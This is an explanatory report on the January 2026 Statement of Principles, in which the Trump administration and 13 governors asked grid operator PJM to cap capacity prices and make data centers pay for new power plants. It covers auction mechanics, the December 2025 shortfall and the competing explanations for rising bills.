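# The January 2026 agreement between the Trump administration and 13 governors on PJM electricity prices

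## How PJM buys generating capacity and why bills rose

On January 16, 2026, the governors of 13 states and two members of President Trump's cabinet, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum and Energy Secretary Chris Wright, signed a nonbinding Statement of Principles on electricity prices. Burgum and Wright lead the White House's National Energy Dominance Council. The signers asked PJM Interconnection, the largest grid operator in the United States, to restrain power costs and to make data centers pay for new power plants. PJM runs the high-voltage grid and the wholesale power markets for about 67 million people in Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states: New Jersey, Delaware, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Virginia, North Carolina, West Virginia, Ohio, Kentucky, Tennessee, Michigan, Indiana and Illinois.

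The dispute centers on PJM's capacity market. Capacity is a commitment to be available to supply power when it is needed most, and buyers pay for it separately from electricity. Plants that run only at peak times earn too little from selling electricity to cover their fixed costs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PJM's Electric Capacity Market* (2025), and capacity payments are meant to fill the gap. In July 2024 the price of capacity jumped to more than nine times its previous level, and it has stayed above that new level since.

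### Who controls what

PJM runs the auctions but cannot change their rules alone. It must file each change with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power sales and interstate transmission and must ensure that rates are "just and reasonable". FERC does not set the auction prices. States decide where power plants may go, issue the permits, and oversee the rates that households pay. PJM has little control over these decisions. When it announced the December 2025 auction results, PJM (2025) counted about 57 gigawatts (57,000 MW) of generation projects that had passed its studies and were free to start construction. Many had stalled over permits, local opposition, equipment or financing.

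*An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, describes the state's failed attempt to get around the auction price. In 2011 the legislature doubted that PJM's yearly prices would get new plants built, so it had the state's utilities sign 15-year contracts for 2,000 MW of new capacity. The plants had to sell into PJM's auction, and utility customers would cover any difference between the auction price and the contract price. Federal courts struck the program down in 2013 and 2014 because it amounted to setting a wholesale price, which only FERC may do. In 2016 the Supreme Court ruled the same way on a similar program in Maryland, but it left states free to support plants as long as the money does not depend on winning in the auction.

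A governor who wants a different auction price therefore has to go through PJM or FERC. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania filed a complaint with FERC in December 2024, and the settlement created the price collar, which temporarily limits the auction price to between about $175 and $325 per MW-day (one megawatt of capacity for one day).

### From a forecast to a price

PJM buys capacity for one delivery year, from June to the following May, in its main capacity auction, the Base Residual Auction. It normally holds the auction three years ahead so a developer who wins a commitment has time to build.

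The process starts with a forecast of peak demand. PJM estimates hourly demand in each zone from past consumption, weather, economic growth and the spread of technologies such as electric cars and rooftop solar. Utilities then report large new customers that the models would miss. Most data center demand enters the forecast this way, and the accuracy of that part of the forecast is disputed.

Next PJM calculates how much capacity would limit shortages to about one day in ten years. It simulates 40,300 years of weather, demand and plant failures at different reserve levels until it finds the level that meets this standard. For 2027/28, the required capacity was 20% above peak demand.

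No plant is available all the time, so PJM counts each type of plant at a fraction of its full output. For 2027/28, a 100 MW eight-hour battery counted as 70 MW, and the fleet average was 77.2%. Multiplying 1.20 by 0.772 to apply this discount gives 0.926. *27/28 BRA Results*, a PJM presentation (Langbein, 2025), lists that factor beside a forecast peak of 164,579 MW. Their product, 152,400 MW, is the reliability requirement, the capacity PJM needs to cover forecast peak demand plus a reserve. It is lower than the peak only because it is measured in discounted megawatts.

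Most households pay the same rate whether or not the grid is short of power, so they have no reason to bid for reliability. PJM draws a demand curve on their behalf. In its current form the curve has three corners:

- At 99% of the reliability requirement, the price is at its maximum, which PJM derives from the estimated cost of building a new gas plant.
- At 101.5%, the price is half the maximum.
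- At 106%, the price is zero.

The curve is steep between its first two corners, where a loss of supply equal to 2.5% of the requirement doubles the price. For a requirement of 152,400 MW, that is about 3,800 MW, or roughly the capacity of four large nuclear reactors. While the price collar applies, it keeps the price from reaching the top of the curve.

Owners of power plants then submit offers, each naming the lowest price at which they would take on a commitment for the year. Customers who agree to cut their consumption on request can make offers too. PJM accepts offers from the cheapest upward until the supply meets the demand curve, and every accepted seller receives the same price. A nuclear plant that offered its capacity at zero gets as much per megawatt as the most expensive gas turbine that PJM accepted. (Prices can differ between zones where transmission lines are too weak to carry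 enough power in.)

Economists have long argued over this single price. Its defenders say it gives owners a reason to offer at their true cost, whereas sellers paid only their own bids would try to guess the clearing price and bid just below it. But when the price is high enough to attract one new plant, every old plant receives it too. Lahvis and colleagues cite an estimate by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that only 7% of a projected $163 billion in capacity payments through 2033 would support new supply.

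PJM also cannot rely on competition to hold offers down. Its independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, checks whether the region could meet its needs without a given supplier and the two largest others. In nearly every auction since 2007, the region could not. PJM therefore caps existing plants' offers. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) still classifies the results of all three auctions from July 2024 to December 2025 as "not competitive".

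### From the price to a household bill

PJM charges the auction price to load-serving entities, the utilities and retail suppliers that buy wholesale power for their customers. Each pays the price in its zone multiplied by its customers' share of the capacity. The cost usually reaches retail rates after some delay, through a process that state regulators oversee.

For a home responsible for 3 kW (0.003 MW), capacity costs just under 9 cents a day, or about $2.60 a month, at the 2024/25 price of $28.92 per MW-day. At $325 per MW-day, it costs 97.5 cents a day, or about $30 a month, if the supplier passes on the cost in full.

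| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Capacity bought times price | Reserve margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.8% |

These prices are for the whole region, but some zones cleared separately. In the July 2024 auction, for 2025/26, the zone around Baltimore cleared at $466.35 and the Dominion zone in Virginia and North Carolina at $444.26. The next two auctions both cleared at the ceiling of the price collar, which changes slightly each time PJM recalculates it. In the decade before 2025/26, regional prices ranged from $28.92 to $164.77, so part of the shock was that customers were used to very low capacity prices.

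Not everyone pays the auction price in full. A utility that owns power plants earns back much of what it pays by selling their capacity, and some suppliers have long-term contracts at other prices. New Jersey has few utility-owned plants or long-term contracts, so its suppliers buy nearly all their capacity in the auction. Average electricity bills there rose by roughly 17 to 20% in 2025. Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey blamed the July 2024 auction for an increase of about $25 a month. That is close to the increase of about $22 for the 3 kW home when the price rose from $28.92 to $269.92. The next price increase, to $329.17, was much smaller, and when PJM (2025) announced it in July 2025, it expected the new price to add 1.5 to 5% to some customers' bills.

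Higher capacity prices explain only part of the rise in bills, and in 2025 the cost of electricity itself contributed more. Wholesale power in PJM cost $67 billion that year, up from $43.5 billion in 2024, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. The market monitor put the increase at $27.15 per megawatt-hour. Electricity itself contributed $16.69 of that, mostly because fuel cost more, while capacity contributed $9.48 and transmission 80 cents. Capacity made up about 16% of the wholesale cost but about 35% of the increase. The $269.92 capacity price applied for only seven months of 2025.

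### The shortfall of December 2025

PJM needed 152,400 MW of capacity for 2027/28. The auction bought 134,478 MW, and utilities that supply their own capacity outside the auction committed another 11,299 MW. PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) reports a shortfall of 6,623 MW. This was the first time the region as a whole had missed the reliability requirement since the auctions began in 2007.

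Other documents, including PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026), give the gap as 6,517 MW. That report presents the results of an inquiry that PJM's rules require after a large shortfall. The two figures differ by 106.5 MW of what PJM calls price responsive demand, meaning customers who have committed to use less when wholesale prices rise. These commitments let PJM plan for a slightly lower peak, so the 6,517 MW figure subtracts them from the requirement before comparing it with the capacity bought. The larger figure uses the full requirement. Both figures are correct, but 6,517 MW is the better measure of what is missing.

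Whether the December auction was the first to fall short of the requirement also depends on who is counting. PJM reported that the July 2025 auction ended 139 MW above the requirement, while the market monitor reported it as 208.7 MW short. Energy Central's *PJM's Latest Capacity Auction* reports that utilities that supply themselves had 347.7 MW to spare. PJM counted that surplus and the market monitor did not, which accounts for the difference. By either count, the July auction ended close to the requirement and the December auction fell short.

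A shortfall projected about 18 months before the delivery year does not mean there will be blackouts. The region would still have a reserve of 14.8%, against a target of 20%. Stu Bresler, a PJM executive, expected the system to end up "very close" to the one-day-in-ten-years reliability standard, because a newer demand forecast would probably be lower, some plants might put off retirement, and some winter-only capacity had gone unsold without summer capacity to pair with.

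The main change between the July and December auctions was higher demand. The reliability requirement rose by 6,295 MW. About three quarters of that came from a higher peak forecast, and the rest from a larger reserve factor. PJM attributed nearly 5,100 MW of the 5,250 MW increase in the forecast to data centers. New plants and upgrades to old ones added 774 MW of supply.

### How much data centers added

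In July 2026 the market monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centers were responsible for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions, which covered 2025/26 through 2028/29. PJM had just held the 2028/29 auction, which cleared at $325 (PJM, 2026).

The market monitor gets such a figure by comparing each auction's result with what it would have been without data centers. It removes their demand from the peak forecast, which lowers the reliability requirement and moves the whole demand curve, and then recalculates the price and quantity. The difference in total revenue, which it attributes to data centers, was about $9.3 billion for 2025/26, $7.3 billion for 2026/27, $6.5 billion for 2027/28 and $6.3 billion for 2028/29.

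The market monitor reports that data centers raised revenue in the auction for 2027/28 by 65.5%, while press reports put their share at 40%. Both percentages describe the same $6.5 billion, but the first is relative to what the auction would have cost without data centers and the second is relative to its actual cost.

Utility Dive reported in January 2026 that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28 was due to data centers that were forecast but did not exist yet. Customers will pay that amount whether or not anyone builds them, because the auction has already fixed the price.

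The 46% is an estimate of how much less everyone would have paid if data centers had not been in the forecast. That is probably what a household cares about, but it differs from the cost of the plants that serve data centers and from how much power data centers use. In the 2026/27 auction, data center demand increased the capacity bought by 0.7% and the revenue by 82.1%. The curve is so steep that a little extra demand raises the price of every megawatt, including those that serve households, and most of the extra revenue goes to plants that were already running.

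The price ceiling limits the measured effect of data centers, so the fall in their share from over 60% in the first auction to 38% in the last does not mean that they matter less. According to the market monitor's figures, data centers would have increased revenue by 278% for 2026/27 and 283% for 2027/28 without the ceiling.

Estimates of this kind are also limited because each changes one thing and leaves the rest of the auction alone. Adding back a few thousand megawatts of closed power plants instead would also have lowered the price a great deal, and the same billions of dollars would have been attributed to plant closures. The shares from separate estimates overlap, so they need not add up to 100%.

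### Closed plants, slow construction and new rules

PJM agrees that data centers are the main cause of the December shortfall, but it lists several others in its inquiry. Between 2011 and 2023 the region lost about 54 GW of generating capacity to retirement, roughly as much as the whole New York grid. This did little harm at the time because new gas plants were replacing old coal plants, demand was flat, and there was capacity to spare. But the retirements used up that spare capacity just before demand rose sharply.

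New plants have been slow to replace it. A backlog of requests to connect to the grid held projects up for years, though PJM says its reforms have since moved the bottleneck elsewhere. Gas turbines and large transformers now take three to four years to get, up from 18 months. Since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 GW of projects that already had signed connection agreements. After delays over rule changes, PJM held the December 2025 auction only about 18 months before the delivery year starts in June 2027. Building a gas plant from scratch takes longer than that, so a high price could keep old plants open but could hardly get new ones built in time.

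The rules are the most contested cause. In December 2022 many gas plants failed during Winter Storm Elliott, and PJM responded by changing how it estimates the risk of shortages and how much credit it gives each type of plant. PJM first used the new method in the July 2024 auction, when the price jumped. PJM found that the method and related changes had reduced supply by about 2,600 MW, which is a large reduction given that a difference of 3,800 MW can double the price.

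Monitoring Analytics now names data centers as the main cause, but it initially blamed these decisions for much of the increase. In September 2024 it concluded that the prices reflected "in significant part" PJM's own definitions of supply and demand. PJM disagreed, arguing that the lower credit for plants had not made the market any tighter, since the requirement was measured in the same discounted megawatts, and that the real effect came from its new estimate of winter risk. But that estimate was also PJM's decision, and it raised the price, though it may well have been the right decision after Elliott.

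The July 2024 auction also left out some plants that were staying open past their planned retirement under special contracts, and it did not require most wind, solar and battery owners to take part. FERC has since approved rules that bring in both groups, but the price still rose to the ceiling. Rule changes probably explain a good part of the first jump but much less of the later rise.

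## Which governors signed, and how the agreement was reached

The governors of all 13 PJM states, eight Democrats and five Republicans, signed the Statement of Principles. PJM also serves Washington, D.C., but Mayor Muriel Bowser did not take part, according to Inside Climate News' *Clean Energy Advocates Criticize 'Glaring' Omission in White House Plan*.

Most of the signers had already worked together in 2025. The last two columns of the table show who wrote to PJM that July to ask for seats on its board, and who joined the governors' group that formed in September.

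| State | Governor who signed | Party | July 2025 letters | September 2025 group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Matt Meyer | Democrat | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois | JB Pritzker | Democrat | Yes | Yes |
| Indiana | Mike Braun | Republican | No | Yes |
| Kentucky | Andy Beshear | Democrat | Yes | No |
| Maryland | Wes Moore | Democrat | Yes | Yes |
| Michigan | Gretchen Whitmer | Democrat | Yes | Yes |
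| New Jersey | Phil Murphy | Democrat | Yes | Yes |
| North Carolina | Josh Stein | Democrat | No | Yes |
| Ohio | Mike DeWine | Republican | Yes, separately | Yes |
| Pennsylvania | Josh Shapiro | Democrat | Yes | Yes |
| Tennessee | Bill Lee | Republican | Yes | Yes |
| Virginia | Glenn Youngkin | Republican | Yes | Yes |
| West Virginia | Patrick Morrisey | Republican | No | No |

New Jersey and Virginia had elected new governors in November 2025, but neither had taken office when the agreement was announced. Youngkin signed for Virginia. His term ended on January 17, the day after the announcement, and Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, succeeded him.

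Murphy was still governor of New Jersey on the day of the announcement, and he signed the letter about the principles that the Governors of Illinois and New Jersey (2026) sent to PJM's board that day. Mikie Sherrill (2026), in *Statement by Governor-elect Mikie Sherrill on Governors' Principles for PJM*, called the principles "a good first step" the same day. David Mills (2026), the chair of PJM's board and its interim president, replied in February to "Gov. Pritzker and former Gov. Murphy" and noted their "endorsement of the principles".

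In a letter on May 5, Mills (2026) reminded the governors of a promise in the Statement of Principles "that you executed". This wording could suggest that all the addressees had signed the statement, but Sherrill, Spanberger and Bowser, who were among them, had not.

PJM reaches well beyond the Mid-Atlantic, and it does not serve New York or New England. The Trump administration nevertheless called the signers "Mid-Atlantic governors", and a Politico headline placed the electricity prices "in the Northeast".

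### How the governors organized in 2025

PJM's members, mostly companies that produce, deliver or trade power, elect its board, and governors have no vote. After the price jump of July 2024, voters blamed governors for electricity bills that PJM's decisions had helped to raise, and in 2025 the governors began to ask for a formal role.

In June 2025, the National Governors Association held a meeting in Washington with staff from each PJM governor's office. According to the association's *Governors Collaborate to Ensure Regional Energy Affordability*, the staff agreed to pursue three ideas: two PJM board members chosen by the states, a conference hosted by the states, and possibly a permanent group of governors.

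The governors asked for board seats first because PJM's leadership was changing. Two long-serving board members had just lost their seats, and the chief executive was about to leave. In mid-July, the nine governors listed in the New Jersey Governor's Office's *Bipartisan Group of Governors Issue Joint Letter to Grid Operator PJM* (2025) asked PJM to reserve two seats for candidates the states would propose together. DeWine supported the request in a separate letter, bringing the number of governors to ten. The request was fairly modest, since PJM's members would still have made the final choice.

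The conference took place on September 22 at the Constitution Center in Philadelphia. More than 500 people attended and another 500 watched online. Staff from the governors' offices led the technical sessions in bipartisan pairs. Shapiro, Moore, Murphy and Youngkin all spoke. Shapiro threatened to take Pennsylvania out of PJM if the grid operator refused to change. The threat was serious because Pennsylvania produces more energy than any other state in the region.

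Later that week 11 governors announced the PJM Governors' Collaborative and signed a statement of intent to develop joint positions and coordinate their dealings with PJM and FERC. The New Jersey Governor's Office's *Following Joint Conference, Bipartisan Governors Collaborate to Address Regional Electricity Grid Challenges* (2025) lists the members. The two missing governors are Beshear of Kentucky, who had signed the July letter, and Morrisey of West Virginia, who had signed neither document, although his state was among the 13 that convened the conference.

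The Collaborative was at first only a forum. On October 8, 2026, all 13 governors and the mayor of Washington, D.C., formally established it as an organization (Knapp, 2026, *Governors unite to demand accountability from power grid operator PJM*). They did so through a memorandum of understanding at a summit in Chicago (Reed, 2026, *Governors sign electric capacity agreement to collaborate in PJM territory*). Kentucky, West Virginia and Washington, D.C., had therefore all joined by then.

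In September 2025 the Collaborative had three reforms to discuss, according to *After Historic Summit in Philadelphia, States Launch PJM Governors Collaborative*, from the Pennsylvania Governor's Office. The governors wanted better demand forecasts, a redesigned capacity auction and a stronger voice for the states inside PJM. The January 2026 statement included the first two as demands, but not the third. Pritzker and Murphy raised the third reform again in their letter to PJM's board on the day of the announcement, writing that the states' limited influence "must change".

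### From proposal to signing in about a week

The White House proposed the meeting and the joint document, and offered to support a longer price cap, all within the week before the signing, a Shapiro aide told the news organization NOTUS (Kramer, 2026, *Shapiro backs plan with Trump admin to slow rising electricity prices*). Shapiro's staff had been talking with the administration for months but had not expected to commit so quickly, and scrambled to assess the plan. Shapiro agreed to come only if the administration backed an extension of the price collar he had won through his 2024 complaint against PJM.

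Both sides claimed to have led the effort. Wright said that Trump had asked the governors to come together, while Shapiro said that the White House was "following Pennsylvania's lead". The governors had organized months earlier, and the price collar was Shapiro's idea, but the White House set the date. The Shapiro aide said the White House also contributed the plan to auction 15-year contracts for new power plants. That idea was not entirely new to the governors, since Pritzker and Murphy had already pressed PJM for some kind of "reliability backstop" during its own talks on data centers.

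The public signing took place on Friday, January 16, in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the White House. Burgum and Wright appeared with Governors Shapiro, Moore and Youngkin. FERC chair Laura Swett also attended, according to the law firm Akin's *White House And Governors Call For PJM Emergency Procurement Auction* (2026). Trump was not due to take part.

Accounts differ on whether DeWine attended the White House event. Reuters' *Youngkin joins governors at White House to unveil deal* (2026), written beforehand, listed him among the governors whom two unnamed sources expected to attend. A local Pennsylvania report, *Pres. Trump's Admin, Gov. Shapiro & States Push Grid Operator For Reforms*, later listed him among those who signed there. But the Associated Press' *White House, governors seek to fix AI-driven power shortages, price spikes* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump administration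 calls on tech companies to pay energy bill* name only Shapiro, Moore and Youngkin. So does the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Governor Shapiro Secures Federal Support to Extend PJM Price Cap*, though the office had every reason to mention a second Republican governor. DeWine probably signed without attending, as most of the 13 did.

The signing date is also unclear, because the signers wrote different dates. In the signed copy from the National Energy Dominance Council (2026), Burgum and Wright dated their signatures January 15, while some governors wrote January 16. Shapiro wrote January 15, but his office announced on January 16 that he had signed "today". The Department of Energy published *Building A More Reliable And Affordable Electricity Supply For Americans* (2026) on January 16, but the text includes the words "Today, January 15, 2026".

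January 16 is the better date for the agreement because the signers met and made it public that day. The PJM Governors' Collaborative (2026) also used that date in a letter to PJM that June. The National Governors Association and some lawyers use January 15.

The White House did not invite PJM. "Therefore we would not attend," PJM spokesperson Jeff Shields said in an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald. PJM also seems to have had no part in drafting the document. Its board had spent months on its own plan for data centers, which it released later that day.

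### What the signers asked for

The document is a set of requests to PJM, followed by a promise from the governors. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *US Data Center Demand* (2026) goes through the requests one by one. The signers urged PJM to:

- **Limit capacity prices.** Extend the price collar to the next two capacity auctions, for 2028/29 and 2029/30.
- **Buy new capacity.** Start a backstop auction by September 2026 and give the new plants it selects 15 years of price certainty.
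- **Charge data centers.** Bill the cost of that auction first to load-serving entities with new data centers that have neither obtained their own new capacity nor agreed to cut their use when power is short.
- **Count only firm demand.** Include a large new customer in the forecast only if it has made a real commitment, such as a signed contract or collateral.
- **Connect plants faster.** Speed up studies of projects waiting to join the grid, with a goal of 150 days or less for each group of projects.
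- **Redesign the capacity market.** Begin work immediately, so that new rules are ready for the auction then planned for May 2027.

In return, the governors promised to "use all available authorities" to have their state utility commissions pass the backstop costs on to those data centers. PJM could not do this itself because states oversee retail rates.

PJM normally consults its members and other interested groups at length before it changes its rules. The signers considered further consultation unnecessary for the backstop auction and asked PJM to file the new rules quickly. They wanted PJM to open a new round of consultation for its other large task, redesigning the capacity market. The Energy Department described the package as "temporary", which fits the price collar and the single auction, but the contracts from that auction could run into the 2040s.

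Some of the administration's publicity went further than the document. The Department of the Interior's *National Energy Dominance Council Announces Landmark Agreement to Restore Grid Reliability* (2026) claimed that leading technology companies had "committed to funding" the new power plants, but no technology company signed the Statement of Principles. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, welcomed the announcement and spoke of "working to offset costs for ratepayers", a much weaker commitment.

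Burgum also said that the plan would power the region "without charging its citizens a cent", but the signers' formula does not guarantee that. If charges to suppliers with new data centers did not cover the whole cost of the auction, PJM would divide the rest among load-serving entities according to how much capacity each still lacked, and some of that money could come from households.

### What "nonbinding" meant in law

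The demands were legally requests, although Wright called them "our directives" and PJM's spokesperson referred to a "White House directive". Trump had used executive orders on other energy issues, as the legal blog Gravel2Gavel pointed out, but this time the administration chose a statement that created no legal duties. Neither the two cabinet secretaries nor the governors have direct authority over PJM, so PJM could have declined every request without breaking the law.

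Most of the demands could take effect only as changes to PJM's tariff, the rulebook that FERC enforces. PJM can propose changes itself under Section 205 of the Federal Power Act, and Akin expected most of the demands to go this way. If PJM refused or moved too slowly, Section 206 would allow a state or another affected party to file a complaint, or FERC to open a case on its own.

The second way is harder because whoever seeks the change must first show that the existing rule is unjust or unreasonable, not just that another rule would be better. Shapiro's 2024 complaint, which he settled, was a Section 206 case.

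Swett's attendance did not commit FERC to approve anything. She had not signed the document, and she held one of the commission's five seats. The commission would have to judge each filing separately.

The governors' promise was also nonbinding, so neither PJM nor the White House could sue a governor for failing to influence a state utility commission. When Mills wrote to the governors in May, he could only "respectfully encourage" them to keep their promise.

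The signers had political leverage. PJM would be much weaker without a state as large as Pennsylvania, and Shapiro had already threatened to pull the state out. Trump had appointed FERC's chair, and the administration was already using FERC to pressure PJM. Neil Chatterjee, a Republican former FERC commissioner, called the plan "bold" but wanted to see more details.

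## What the administration and the governors each wanted from PJM

Eight Democratic governors and the administration signed this document, asking PJM to make data centers pay for new power plants. The administration, however, blamed Democratic energy policy for high prices. On January 15, the date beside his signature, Wright told an energy conference that Democratic states with emissions targets had pushed prices up. "Data centers are not the problem. They're the answer," Wright said, according to Kramer.

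The two sides disagreed about what had caused the shortage, but they wanted similar things from PJM over the next few years.

### Pressures on both parties

Electricity prices nationwide rose 6.7% in the year to December 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump unveils plan to shift power costs to AI data centers* (2026). Before taking office, Trump had promised to cut prices in half. In the week of the signing, he wrote on social media that he never wanted Americans to pay higher electricity bills because of data centers. Moore said at the White House event that energy prices were "some of the main concerns that I hear", and Shapiro talked about families struggling to afford groceries, doctor's visits and power.

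Reporters also saw an electoral motive. *Trump launches bid to tame electricity prices in the Northeast* (Colman and Siegel, 2026) connected the plan to voters' anger in several swing states before the November 2026 midterm elections, which threatened the narrow Republican majority in Congress. Kramer noted that electricity prices had been a prominent issue in the 2025 governors' races in New Jersey and Virginia, and that Shapiro and Moore were possible Democratic candidates for president in 2028. An electoral motive is plausible, but the two federal departments and the two governors did not mention elections in their announcements.

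Both sides also feared power shortages. The administration's main press release, the Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Calls for Emergency Power Auction to Build Big Power Plants* (2026), cited the failed December auction and warned of blackouts. DeWine, a Republican, and Moore, a Democrat, called for new plants to be built quickly.

Neither side wanted to drive data centers away. The Department of the Interior listed "rapid expansion of data-center development" among the aims of the agreement, and the governors had investments to protect. *Governors push PJM to hold down power costs* (Behr, 2025) reported that Amazon had announced $20 billion of data centers in Pennsylvania in June 2025 and that Google had pledged another $9 billion in Virginia that August. In the prepared text of *Governor Shapiro's Remarks on Securing Federal Support to Extend PJM Price Cap* (Pennsylvania Governor's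 Office), Shapiro said he thought the state could work with companies like Amazon and still protect consumers.

Charging data centers for new plants would let politicians welcome the industry while promising voters that they wouldn't have to pay for the plants. Shapiro had abandoned this position by November 2026, and his reversal on data centers was drawing scrutiny as he prepared for a possible presidential run, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Will Josh Shapiro's Data Center Past Haunt his Political Future?* (2026).

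### The administration's case

Wright and Burgum argued that the region had closed too many plants that could run around the clock. The Department of Energy called these "baseload" plants and included coal, natural gas and nuclear. Wright blamed the Biden administration's "forceful closures of coal and natural gas plants", and Burgum blamed "the Green New Scam". The department accused PJM of favoring wind and solar, which depend on the weather, and wanted the agreement to produce more than $15 billion of new baseload plants.

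The administration wanted the power for factories as well as data centers. Burgum spoke of "the steel of Pennsylvania, the manufacturing of Ohio and the ships of Virginia". The Energy Department added that the country needed far more round-the-clock power to "win the AI race". It did not name a rival in its press release or fact sheet, but American officials who use the phrase usually mean China. The administration had already connected electricity to the AI race in its July 2025 AI plan, "Winning the Race". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) describes that plan as an effort to remove energy bottlenecks to "AI supremacy".

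The administration wanted new plants built but also supported a ceiling on capacity prices, even though high prices are supposed to attract builders. The Energy Department presented the ceiling as a limit on what existing plants could earn. New plants would get 15-year contracts through the backstop auction, so in principle PJM could pay enough to get them built without paying every old plant the same price.

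### Did PJM force 17 GW offline?

The Energy Department's most specific accusation was that PJM "forced nearly 17 gigawatts of reliable baseload power generation offline" during the Biden administration. The dates are unclear because the department attributed the 17 GW to "the Biden years" in one part of its fact sheet and to 2020–2025 in another. The second period also includes all of 2020 and most of 2025, when Trump was president.

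The word "forced" is a bigger problem, because the owner of a power plant decides when to close it. PJM's *Proposed Tariff Revisions for Generator Deactivation* (2025), a filing with FERC, describes the rules then in force, which required owners to give at least 90 days' notice before closing a plant. PJM then studied whether the transmission system could do without the plant, while the market monitor checked for market power problems. If the grid needed upgrades first, PJM could ask the owner to keep the plant running until they were finished, and the owner could recover the cost of doing so. But the owner could refuse and close the plant on schedule, whatever the effect on reliability.

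In 2005, FERC rejected PJM's request for the power to make owners keep their plants running, because PJM had not shown that it had the authority to do so beyond a reasonable notice period. PJM's fact sheet *Generation Deactivation* (2025) states that the company has "no authority to order plants to continue operating". PJM therefore could not have stopped the owners from closing the 17 GW. Owners, not PJM, start the closure process by giving notice.

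According to PJM, owners may close an old plant because newer plants undercut it or because repairs would cost too much. Environmental rules may also require upgrades that would make the plant uncompetitive, and sometimes the law requires it to shut.

The administration's criticism is partly justified where environmental laws or rules close a plant, though it applies more to legislators and environmental regulators than to PJM. In a March 2026 planning study, PJM (2026) examined closures driven by the Illinois Climate and Equitable Jobs Act, the Virginia Clean Economy Act, New Jersey's limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, and federal policy.

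Policy also accounts for most of another number in the Energy Department's fact sheet, the roughly 40 GW "at risk" of retiring by 2030. This matches an estimate from a report that PJM (2023) had published three years earlier. According to Daily Energy Insider, the 40 GW consisted of:

- 25 GW that might close because of government policies
- 3 GW that might close for economic reasons
- 6 GW whose owners had announced their closure
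- 6 GW that had already closed in 2022

The market monitor gave economics more weight. It estimated that 19.6 GW could retire for regulatory reasons before 2030, while 33.8 GW might be unable to cover its costs, Utility Dive reported. It added that higher market prices would keep some of that capacity open. Both estimates mostly concern future closures, so neither establishes why the 17 GW closed.

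The Energy Department's own figures also show that much of the decline fell outside the Biden years. The department counted about 60 GW of plants that had retired or were due to retire between 2011 and 2028, including 42.7 GW of coal plants. If the 17 GW includes all the coal, gas and nuclear capacity that closed from 2020 to 2025, at least 25 GW of the coal closures came before 2020 or were planned for after 2025.

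A more defensible charge would be that PJM's capacity market paid old plants too little to stay open. Capacity prices were low for most of the decade before July 2024, and PJM wrote the market's rules, subject to FERC's approval. But the region had spare capacity for much of that time, and paying plants too little to stay open is different from ordering them to close.

### Other explanations for the shortage

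Governors Shapiro and Moore also blamed PJM, but for keeping new plants out rather than for losing old ones, which was the administration's complaint. Shapiro said PJM had been "too damn slow" to let new plants connect, according to Akin, and Moore complained of "an energy market that blocks new supply". PJM, which was not at the White House to respond, was a convenient target for both parties.

Some clean energy advocates agreed with the governors about the problem but doubted the proposed solution. Jon Gordon of Advanced Energy United, a trade group, said the line to connect to PJM's grid had effectively been "closed for maintenance" for nearly four years and that the plan would not fix it, according to Axios' *Trump, governors push tech companies to pay for rising power costs*. The signers did ask for faster connection studies. Jigar Shah, who ran the Energy Department's loan office under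 Biden, argued that batteries were the only way for data centers to add power and lower rates within the year.

In September 2025 the market monitor, Joseph Bowring, wrote that conditions in the capacity market were "almost entirely the result of load additions from data centers". Wright's claim that data centers were not the problem is hard to reconcile with Bowring's statement, even allowing for the limits of the market monitor's method.

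West Virginia does not fit well with the argument that regions pay more because they closed coal plants. The state still relies heavily on coal, yet its electricity rates are among the fastest-rising in the country. Mountain State Spotlight, a local news organization, attributes this partly to coal, which is now more expensive than some other sources, and partly to a shrinking population, which leaves fewer people to share the costs.

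The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission gave a more balanced account in September 2026, when it introduced a study of the region's power supply by the consulting firm Synapse Energy Economics. The commission blamed rising prices on rapid growth in demand, particularly from data centers, and on years of plant closures and the slow addition of new plants. PJM reached a similar conclusion in its inquiry into the December shortfall, and this explanation is consistent with part of each side's argument.

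### Shapiro's price cap and his threat to leave

Shapiro's main demand was to extend the price cap, and he made this a condition of taking part. The Pennsylvania Governor's Office estimated that the extension would save customers across the region about $27 billion. Shapiro, who called himself "an all-of-the-above energy Governor", also wanted more power plants of every type.

He threatened to take Pennsylvania out of PJM if it did not meet these demands. At the Philadelphia conference in September 2025 he said that if PJM did not give states more of a say, approve energy projects faster and hold down costs, "then Pennsylvania will look to go it alone". He said PJM had "months, not years". Four months later, standing beside two cabinet secretaries, he called PJM a "faceless bureaucratic organization" and repeated that Pennsylvania would be "forced to go at it alone" if it did not change.

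Youngkin made a milder version of the threat in Philadelphia. He was working on legislation that would let Virginia reconsider its place in PJM, but he added, "This doesn't mean that we are walking away."

PJM's members are companies, so a state cannot resign from it directly. Mark Christie, a Republican and former FERC chair, told Behr that states regulate their utilities, and the utilities would leave if their states told them to. The governors had proposed two people for PJM's board that year, Christie and Allison Clements, a Democrat and former FERC commissioner. The board rejected both, citing its rules for filling vacancies, which helps explain why the governors were discussing departure by September.

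Carrying out the threat to leave PJM would have caused problems for both Pennsylvania and the rest of the region. Pennsylvania exports more energy than any state except Texas, so losing its power plants would hurt the other states. But Pennsylvania required its utilities to separate from power generation years ago and now relies on PJM's markets for its supply, so it would need to build or join another market before leaving.

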